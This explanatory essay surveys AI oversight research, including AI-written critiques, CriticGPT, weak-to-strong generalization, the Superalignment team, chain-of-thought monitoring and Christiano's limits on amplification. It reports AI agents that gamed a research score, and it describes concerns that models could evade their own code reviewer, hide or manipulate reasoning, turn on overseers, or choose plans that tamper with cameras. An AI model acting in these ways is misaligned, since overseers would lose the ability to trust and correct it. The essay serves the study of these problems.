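*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) studied whether a model's criticism helps people notice flaws. The models had to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. When one model wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, a useful critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The researchers trained each model on human examples of both summaries and critiques, so the critic had the same abilities as the writer.

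They then asked labelers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Half of the labelers worked alone, and half also saw eight critiques from the best model, ordered by its own estimate of how helpful each one was. Some summaries were written by the model, some by people doing their best, and some by people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. For each question, a different labeler worked on each combination of summary and assistance.

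Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, labelers working alone found something wrong 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With assistance, they found something wrong 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether labelers were simply accepting bad criticism by using the misleading summaries, whose writers knew what they had hidden. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone. The writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid and 73% of the others', so the extra criticisms were about as good.

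But most of the additional flaws were minor, and people's own critiques were still more helpful than the model's. The task was also fairly easy, taking a labeler at most about ten minutes. It is a reasonable test of whether critiques can make people more careful, but people could have found these flaws themselves by looking harder.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that larger models wrote better critiques. They also wrote summaries with fewer obvious flaws, which were harder to criticize, but scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. If that continued, critics could keep up with the models they were judging. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

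### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

A critic might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to show a person why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged which critique had found the more serious valid flaw.

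Choosing blindly would give a score of 50% against a random answer from the pair. Choosing perfectly would give 75%, because half the time the random answer is already the better one, which counts as a tie:

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

The difference between the two methods' scores measures the gap between what the model can detect and what it can explain. On summaries, choosing answers by the model's own estimates gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

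The evidence is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Logic puzzles showed a similar gap, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The test favored critiques because a person (for the summaries) or a program (for the other tasks) always checked whether they were valid, so a model could benefit from a lucky guess. But a model's estimate may depend on things that aren't flaws, such as the style of a labeler whose answers were often poor.

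The gap matters in training because, if people penalize only the flaws that a critic points out, a model can raise its score by producing flaws that the critic doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not address flaws that a model cannot put into words, and that this might be a core difficulty of alignment. They referred to ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, published a few months earlier.

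### Critiques of code

Two years later, OpenAI tried critique on more realistic work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF, whereas Saunders and colleagues had relied on imitation.

Evaluators can't easily grade a critique if they don't know what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors had access to a critic model and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because people agreed less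 about which critiques were good.

Other contractors from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote critiques by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. Evaluators, who did not know the source of each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues estimated that getting the same improvement just by making the model larger would have taken about 30 times as much computation in its original training.

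CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than people. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 versions of each critique and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of comments.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a score of 2.4. If λ = 0.1 is added for each comment, the short critique ranks higher, at 3.2 to 2.9. If λ is 0.3, the long one ranks higher, at 3.9 to 3.6. The researchers did not know which value of λ would be best for training other models.

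Contractors who could edit CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors' reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs. This is good evidence that using critique models to help human reviewers works well, at least on short programs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second labeler gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from selection, since reviewers saw critiques only for answers that CriticGPT had already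 flagged, but identifying which answers to review again is also useful.

### One level of amplification, or a replacement?

Saunders and colleagues put critique on the same scale as debate, using the complexity analogy from the debate proposal. With imitation, people have to do the task themselves, which is level 0. With RLHF they have to notice an answer's flaws, which is level 1. With a critic they only have to decide whether a flaw it points out is real, which is level 2. An answer then passes if

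for every critique C, H judges C to be invalid.

At level 3, another model would criticize the critiques, and the condition would become

for every critique C, there is a reply R that H accepts as refuting C.

Each further level corresponds to another turn in a debate or another round of recursive reward modeling. Critique also looks like a very small case of amplification. The person has to answer the hard question of whether an answer is good, and asks a model one subquestion about what is wrong with it. Training a new model on the person's assisted judgments would complete one round of amplification.

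Neither study completed recursive reward modeling. Saunders and colleagues left training on assisted judgments and critics of critics for later. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better bug-finding would lead to better models, because testing this directly was too expensive. They called critique "only the first step of recursive reward modeling", and did not know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critique would be suitable for it. In two years OpenAI had built a much better critic, but its published work had not reached the second step.

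Critique also drops factored cognition, the part of amplification that Ought had spent years testing. There is only one subquestion, it is always the same, and the critic sees the whole answer, so the success or failure of critics is almost no evidence about factored cognition. Amplification also used HCH to define a good answer as the one people would reach with much more thought and help, while with one round of critique, a good answer is whatever a person still accepts after reading the criticism.

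Critique is one level of amplification in theory, but in practice it replaced most of the rest of the method. OpenAI postponed recursion and debate, though it still named both as methods it wanted to use. It seems to have dropped the debates between people altogether, since nothing in the 2022 plan corresponded to them. OpenAI cited no result against amplification as a reason for these choices.

Obfuscated arguments, the main difficulty OpenAI's debate research had uncovered, would have been a poor reason to prefer critique. A critic helps only when it can find a flaw and explain it to a person, and neither debater can do that when an argument is obfuscated. McAleese and colleagues noted that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to pin down, but they had not studied such bugs. Getting around obfuscated arguments would have required a way to train models that did not depend on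 explaining every mistake.

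## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and why did OpenAI take it up?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels to outperform that supervisor. Amplification tries to improve the supervisor, while this approach relies on the model to learn what the labels were meant to teach despite the mistakes in them. OpenAI took it up in 2023 because some tasks may be too hard for people to judge even with an AI critic's help. Its researchers presented it as an addition to scalable oversight and did not cite any failure of amplification.

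### The Superalignment team's plan

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's first target, taken from the 2022 plan, was an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

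The team needed a way to train this system on tasks that people could not grade. One group worked on scalable oversight and built CriticGPT. Another took up a proposal by the researcher Collin Burns and studied how models generalize from human supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise. Leike wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that he probably wouldn't have come up with the idea himself, but that the team quickly saw it was worth pursuing.

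In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued that work on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling had addressed the main problem, how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, but mostly through theory and toy problems. Experiments with real human feedback, such as the book summaries and the critiques, they said, had used models that were not beyond human ability. They wanted experiments that addressed the main problem and gave quick results. Theirs needed no human participants and could use any pair of models.

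### Learning from flawed labels

Burns and colleagues let a small model play the part of the human supervisor and a large model play the part of the superhuman AI. Each experiment had three steps:

1. The small model trains on correct answers to a task and then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. The large model trains on those labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers, which shows how well it could have done.

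They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the large model achieved:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and a copy of the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The performance gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a value of 1 means it did as well as the copy trained on correct answers.

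A model that can write complicated code probably also has some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The labels therefore only have to indicate which of the model's many existing abilities the supervisor wants it to use, without teaching it a new one.

Whether this works depends a lot on the kind of mistakes in the labels. If a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 40% of the time, at random, a student that learns the most common label for each kind of question could get every answer right. But if the supervisor is wrong about every question that contains a double negative, the most common label for those questions is wrong, and a student that detects the pattern will learn the mistake.

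In amplification, the standard for a good answer comes from how a person divides questions and combines the results. In weak-to-strong generalization, the strong model must already have a suitable standard, and the labels only have to elicit it. This could avoid the problem of obfuscated arguments, since nobody has to find the faulty step in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano had wanted something like this in 2020. But this approach also leaves people with no argument to check.

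### Results on language, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The models had to answer 22 sets of language questions, find the best first move in chess puzzles, and predict which of ChatGPT's responses people preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped most |
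|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 percentage points |

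Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, even though they were trained only to reproduce the supervisors' labels. But the results were worst on reward modeling, the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without improvements.

The biggest improvement came from what they called an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training penalizes the student for disagreeing with the weak label. The new method also penalizes it for being unsure of its own answer. In simplified form, the student minimizes

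(1 − α) × (−ln P(weak label)) + α × (−ln P(student's own answer)),

where P is the probability the student gives to an answer and α is the weight on its own opinion. Suppose the student favors "yes" but the label is "no". If α is 0, the penalty is lowest when the student gives "yes" no probability at all. If α is 0.75, the penalty is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 75%, so it can keep its answer.

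This method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on these questions after learning from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2. The method can also preserve a student's confident mistakes, and on some datasets it made no difference or made results worse.

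Bootstrapping, the method that helped with chess, resembles the training loop of iterated amplification. A small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels examples for the next, and so on. But the original supervisor contributes only to the first round, whereas in iterated amplification a person works with the latest model in every round and can correct it. Bootstrapping helped little on language questions and not at all on reward modeling.

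### When the student copies the mistakes

In its own follow-up experiments, the research group EleutherAI described a problem with training on flawed labels. The student gets the best training score by predicting the supervisor's mistakes too, so the method depends on the student not fitting the labels too well. With unlimited data, a student that simply fitted the labels would copy its supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap.

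Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. When they cheated by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training, the share of the gap recovered on language questions rose by 15 percentage points. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

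They then made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

This is an extreme test, but it may be closer to the real problem than the main experiments. The large models had never trained on text written by small models, so they had little practice at predicting small models' mistakes. Future models will have trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably predict human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this difference may have made their results look too good.

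Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that the models had probably seen similar questions, along with good human answers, during their original training. Models will have no such examples of superhuman work to learn from, so superhuman ability may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a newer vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The newer model did much better than AlexNet, so a student model can outperform its supervisor without having seen the right answers before.

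Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences, but did not use them to train another model with reinforcement learning. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still have errors that another model learns to exploit when it is trained to score highly.

### Why Leike wanted to combine the two approaches

Leike thought that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization could each solve the problem alone if they worked perfectly. Since neither was likely to, he expected OpenAI to use both. Scalable oversight would improve the labels, and generalization would extend them to cases that people still couldn't judge. Ansh's *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also describes them as compatible approaches to the same problem.

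One of Leike's examples kept the recursion of amplification. A model would repeatedly split a task until it reached pieces it could not divide further, and a reward model trained with weak-to-strong methods would supervise those pieces. In another, people would judge a set of debates, and a strong model would learn from their verdicts how to judge new debates.

He also made a rough estimate of how much each approach had to contribute. His educated guess was that the models he wanted to align would have up to about 10,000 times the effective training computation of human-level models. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the fact that judging work is easier than producing it might cover another 10 to 100, leaving a factor of 10 to 100 for scalable oversight. He thought the whole gap might correspond to two or three rounds of recursive reward modeling.

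Leike had serious doubts about relying on generalization alone. Using it on tasks that nobody can check requires a "leap of faith", and he thought a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking that leap and could choose that moment to turn on them. He preferred to use generalization to check models. For instance, developers could train a model with scalable oversight, then see whether a reward model trained separately with weak-to-strong methods agreed with its behavior. Each additional check would make it harder for a model to lie consistently.

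### How the Superalignment team ended

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

Leike gave his reasons in public posts. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that his disagreements with the company's leadership had reached a "breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power over the previous few months. He did not suggest in those posts that the research had failed.

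The more specific claims about computing power come from the press. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed about six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said the team never got anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

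OpenAI's promise was vague, so it is hard to say exactly how far the company fell short. One source said the team never learned whether the promised computing power would come as 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start.

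Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company's safety work would focus more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

### Follow-ups at other laboratories

When they announced the results, Burns, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI helped others continue the research by releasing code and launching a $10 million grants program for work on aligning superhuman AI. Many follow-up papers try to explain why the effect occurs. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats it as a way of drawing out features from knowledge the strong model already has, much as Burns and colleagues had supposed. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the role of the model's original training. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for learning when to trust the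 weak teacher.

Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, used the problem to test whether AI could do alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two people spent seven days improving four existing methods on a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

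Anthropic next tried the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding. The other recovered 75% on math but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic used the best method to train a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a limited test, because Anthropic tried only one method with a simple scoring system. Still, the agents had probably found methods suited to the particular models and data they were given.

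The agents could also send any idea to a server and get back its score, which Anthropic had calculated from correct answers. Nobody will have correct answers for work that people cannot judge, which is the situation the research is about. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets for the final tests.

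Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but the example shows how quickly a capable system can learn to exploit a research score.

Progress has been slower on tasks with no clear right answer. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. The team didn't know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for did not benefit from reasoning.

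### OpenAI's alignment work in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's recent accounts of its alignment work describe AI systems that check other AI systems, but they don't describe debate or splitting up tasks as methods of supervision. OpenAI may still study these methods without publishing the results.

The clearest descendant of the earlier research is a code-review tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. Their tool can read a whole codebase and run the code. It checks every proposed change at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

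CriticGPT's developers had not known how best to balance real bugs against false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs so that programmers would not start ignoring the tool. They wanted comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance saves 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, a net loss, so the reviewer should leave it out.

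Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer found many known bugs with much less computation than it takes to write code, which supports the old assumption that judging is easier than producing. But as Trębacz and colleagues reduced its computation further, its performance fell faster on code written by AI, the code it most needs to check. The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

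In a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presented the reviewer as an example of scalable oversight in practice. The reviewer still provides only a single round of critique, with no second model to dispute its comments.

Other work focuses on AI agents that act on their own. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, one team monitors agents' actions and tests models for problems such as hidden actions and scheming. It also studies how to use the monitors' findings in training without making the monitors less reliable. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

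Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, gave the fullest recent account in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He described two main ways of training models to be aligned. One rewards the model for actions that an evaluator, usually another AI, judges to be consistent with written principles. The other builds on good patterns that the model learned in its original training. He did not mention weak-to-strong generalization by name, but he called generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment and said that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of it.

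OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because OpenAI cannot predict how its training will generalize. It rewards the results of this reasoning and tries not to judge the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Ought had recommended nearly the opposite in 2022, when it wanted people to supervise the steps as well as the results. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's method was becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

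## What limits did Paul Christiano find in amplification?

Christiano came to doubt that a tree of people could reproduce what a model learns from vast amounts of data. In amplification, people reach an answer by reasoning in small steps. But much of a language model's knowledge comes from faint patterns across billions of sentences, and nobody can write down the steps that lead to it. Christiano has said that by early 2018, before Ought's group experiments and OpenAI's announcement of iterated amplification, he thought the method needed fundamental additions.

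Christiano wrote, in a reply to Rohin Shah under his own essay *My research methodology* (2021), that until mid-2017 he had thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work "without too many big changes". He called this a bit of a simplification.

### Learning inside the tree

Christiano remembered discussing translation as a hard case at a workshop around 2016. A translator relies on a feel for both languages that she can't fully put into words. If amplification splits up a sentence and gives each assistant one phrase, nobody can apply that feel to the whole sentence.

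Wei Dai took up this example in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). He compared a translator's knowledge to information in the deep layers of a neural network, which comes out only when the network gets the kind of input it was trained on. He thought people's sense of what it means to be helpful might get lost in the same way. Christiano had already accepted part of this, and Dai quoted him as writing that with small pieces "we will lose certain abilities".

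Christiano hoped the system could use outside sources, such as texts and human experts, to learn what it had lost. Around 2016 he thought this learning might happen within the tree. To interpret an unfamiliar phrase, for instance, one assistant could look for other sentences that contain it, and others could judge whether a proposed meaning fits each sentence. He knew keeping such a process aligned would be a big problem. He also began to think that amplification might at best supply an "enlightened prior", a well-considered set of beliefs to start from when learning from evidence.

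### A language with no bilingual speakers

Christiano explained the difficulty most clearly in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (September 2020). Suppose developers train a language model on plenty of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. They have no translations, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in each, so in some sense it knows what a Klingon sentence means. The problem is how to train it to do its best to tell an English speaker what the sentence means.

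Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues note in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* that neural networks can sometimes translate between two languages with little or no parallel text. Christiano knew of such methods but doubted that they drew on everything a model understood. He also wanted a solution that would work for problems other than translation.

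RLHF fails immediately, because an evaluator who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations is better. Debate also has trouble when, for example, one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They can cite sentences that contain the word, but each sentence is only weak evidence.

In an invented example, each of 1,000 independent sentences favors the right meaning by odds of 1.01 to 1. Together, they favor it by about 21,000 to 1 (1.01 to the power of 1,000). A debate that follows a single path ends with one sentence, which gives the judge odds of only 1.01 to 1.

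A tree could give each sentence to a different assistant and then combine the results. But to interpret a sentence, an assistant has to know what the other words in it mean, and those meanings depend on further sentences that contain "qapla" or other disputed words. The subquestions may therefore be no easier than the original question. The model may not be able to help with them either, since it has no complete memory of the texts it learned from, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list the conversations that taught her each word.

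A commenter suggested having the model write an English-Klingon dictionary. Christiano replied that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, which is why a person with only a Spanish-English dictionary translates badly.

Christiano thought developers would face the same problem in many other areas. For example, a model might recommend a business plan based on intuition. If users ignore the recommendation, they may fall behind competitors who trust such advice. If they follow it, they can supervise the model only by the results of its advice, which is the kind of supervision amplification was meant to avoid.

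### Why distillation does not solve the problem

Amplification normally handles large trees through distillation, in which the model learns the answers to subquestions so that nobody has to work them out again. Distillation does not help when the tree is used to learn from data.

Such a tree could start by splitting the data in half. A separate assistant would summarize the evidence in each half, and a person would combine the two summaries. Each assistant would split its half in the same way, and so on down to single documents. A billion documents would require combining summaries about a billion times.

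Christiano saw two obstacles. The first is that the summaries are too large for the model to memorize. Each summary has to keep every weak clue that might matter later, so the larger ones could contain nearly as much information as the finished model. A model with room for the final result does not have room for all the earlier summaries too.

The second obstacle is that working out the summaries again whenever someone asks a question would take too much computation. Training a model on a trillion words takes roughly three billion times as much computation as having it read or write 1,000 words, so going back over even a thousandth of the training data would take about three million times as much as a 1,000-word answer.

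Ordinary training avoids both obstacles because it never produces the summaries. It makes many small changes to a single set of weights and keeps those that improve predictions. The result is compact, but it doesn't include the reasons for believing it. Christiano added that, because of obfuscated arguments, amplification and debate would probably not work with very large trees even if a model could memorize them.

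### What he had written by January 2019

Christiano wrote his account of these doubts about three years after they arose, but an earlier post supports much of it. In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), he asked whether a system such as HCH could be better informed than any simpler computation. He needed this to be true because a computation with information its overseers lack could use it against them.

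To define "better informed", he imagined an observer who learns what both systems believe. If system A gives a 70% chance of rain and computation C gives 40%, the observer should settle on 70%. More generally, for any bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)],

where E_A and E_C are the expectations of A and C, E is the observer's expectation, and Φ stands for any reasonably simple fact about what A and C believe. Once the observer knows A's estimate, learning C's should make no difference. A design for A is "universal" if some version of it, perhaps slightly larger than C, passes this test for every C.

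The hardest cases were computations that search for a program that fits past data and then apply it to new questions. Christiano described several things such a program might do:

- It might make deductions from a set of axioms. HCH could follow the deductions, see that they fit the data and conclude that the axioms are probably true.
- It might simulate a room atom by atom. HCH would then also need to work out which atoms make up the people in the room.
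- It might reason in a way unfamiliar to people, with no clear argument in its favor except that it works.

Christiano was "tentatively optimistic" about coping with systems that design their own successors, but much more worried about opaque programs that people trust only because they work. He also wrote that even if HCH or debate was universal in theory, any practical version would need additional ideas.

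This post confirms that he held the view by January 2019, though not that he held it a year earlier. Ought had finished its first group sessions only weeks before, and OpenAI did not run its physics debates until the second half of 2019. His doubts therefore can't have come from the results of those debates or of Ought's work on judging answers.

### Knowledge that people cannot check

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) described the problem more generally. He called information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that is right about checkable facts is also right about that information. For example, a model that learns to predict the next day may also be right about the next month. He called all other information inaccessible.

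Alice's next words are accessible, since anyone can wait and listen, but her thoughts are not, even if a model represents them in order to predict her words. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint gave the example of a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a model to predict the planets' positions and check its predictions every night, but they would not learn from this what the model had learned about why planets move.

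Asking the model directly may not work. Developers could reward it for plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts, but a capable model could earn the same reward by predicting which answers they would like most. This might even be easier to learn, because the model would not have to translate its own representation of Alice into words. ARC later focused its work on eliciting latent knowledge on this problem.

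*My research methodology* describes how amplification could fail as a result. A model learns about the physical world from a huge amount of video. It can then predict events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable, so developers who refuse to use them fall behind. Developers who use them and choose plans by how good the predicted video looks may pick a plan in which an unseen computer tampers with the cameras. Assistants could warn an overseer about many bad consequences, but not this one, because no assistant can access the information about that computer.

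Christiano compared developers who rely only on accessible information to a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on things it can measure. Such a company would use up its customers' goodwill, let its code become impossible to maintain, and lose to a competitor with good judgment about these things. With AI, that competitor might be a system with harmful goals. People specifically need information about whether a plan is really good for them to be accessible, but danger can arise if some other long-term goal is accessible to an AI that can plan with everything it knows.

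Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own for AI at every level of capability. But he didn't know of any approach that did better on this problem, and he still called iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". He later told Wei Dai that he wrote the essay more to explain hard cases he had already described in January 2019 than to report a change of mind.

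### Imitative generalization

A month after that essay, Christiano proposed a repair, which he first called learning the prior. Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Ordinary training searches for weights that fit the data, whether or not people can make sense of them. Imitative generalization instead searches for background knowledge that people can understand, and picks the z that maximizes

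log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here z is the background knowledge, which might be a set of written instructions. P_H(z) is the probability a person gives z before seeing the data. The data are questions xᵢ with known answers yᵢ, and P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability the person gives the right answer when taking z as true. The first term is higher for knowledge that people find plausible, and the sum is higher for knowledge that helps them predict the answers.

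Barnes's example is identifying dog breeds. In the labeled photos every husky happens to be standing on snow, but in the new photos some are on grass. One possible z says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another says that a photo with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky. Suppose there are 100 labeled photos, and a person using either description gives the right label a probability of 0.9 each time. With made-up values for the person's initial beliefs, the scores are:

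| | Wolf-like dog | White bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the photos | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Sum over 100 photos | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| Total score | −15.1 | −22.0 |

The labeled photos don't distinguish between the two descriptions, so the person chooses the one that seems more plausible. But strong enough evidence can outweigh that judgment. If people using the first description had given the right labels a probability of only 0.8, its score would have been −26.9, and the second description would have scored higher.

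People then use the winning description to label some of the new photos, including huskies on grass, and a network learns from those labels to label the rest as people would. The network only has to imitate people on photos like those they have labeled. People decide how to apply the lessons of the old photos to the new ones, rather than leaving that to the network.

This addresses the problem of learning from data because nobody has to take in the whole dataset. A person judges how plausible z is and what z implies about one example at a time. For Klingon, z could be a second model that explains phrases. People would use its explanations to guess the next word of Klingon texts, and training would improve the explanations until the guesses were good. The same explanations would then help people judge translations.

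For harder tasks, z might be as large as a library, and people would need amplification or debate to find and judge the relevant parts. Christiano's fix therefore kept amplification as part of a larger method. On AXRP, Barnes likewise described imitative generalization as an addition to debate.

### Where the repair fails

Barnes called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", mainly because nobody knew what form z should take. Searching through long texts is hard, and some knowledge may be nearly impossible to put into words. Pictures might help someone recognize dogs, but it's much less clear what would help them understand how proteins fold.

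Another option is to make z a neural network with labels that explain its parts. But the labels could be wrong. If someone labeled a snow detector as a husky detector, people would still classify the training photos just as well. The method would depend on people noticing that the detector responds to snow rather than to ears or fur.

The Klingon version has a similar weakness. One commenter pointed out that the second model could tell people the next word, which would make their guesses perfect without explaining anything. Christiano called his plan for Klingon a "vague hope". He thought it might work passably for translation, where it could be enough to have a crude rule that the second model should mostly explain what terms mean.

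In *My research methodology*, Christiano described a deeper failure. Suppose the best z describes the world as atoms and includes a way to read the video data directly off them. People could then predict the video perfectly without knowing which atoms make up a person or a camera. Let b be the additional knowledge that connects atoms to people and cameras. Adding b changes the first term of the score to

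log P_H(z and b) = log P_H(z) + log P_H(b | z).

The last term is negative unless b is certain, and the sum over the data stays the same because b does not improve any prediction. If people think b has a 50% chance of being true, including it lowers the score by about 0.7. The search therefore leaves out b, even though people need it to tell whether someone is tampering with the cameras.

Christiano found a mistake in this story. A computer that is part of the world can't simulate that world in full detail. But he thought the same thing could happen with any model that was simpler than the human picture of the world, or just alien to it. He concluded that he had to improve or replace the obvious versions of imitative generalization.

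Irving also saw a remaining problem. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), he suggested that safety might depend on a tolerably small gap between what people could work out and what the model detected. Otherwise, something like eliciting latent knowledge might have to keep the model from acting on anything people couldn't interpret.

### How strong are these arguments?

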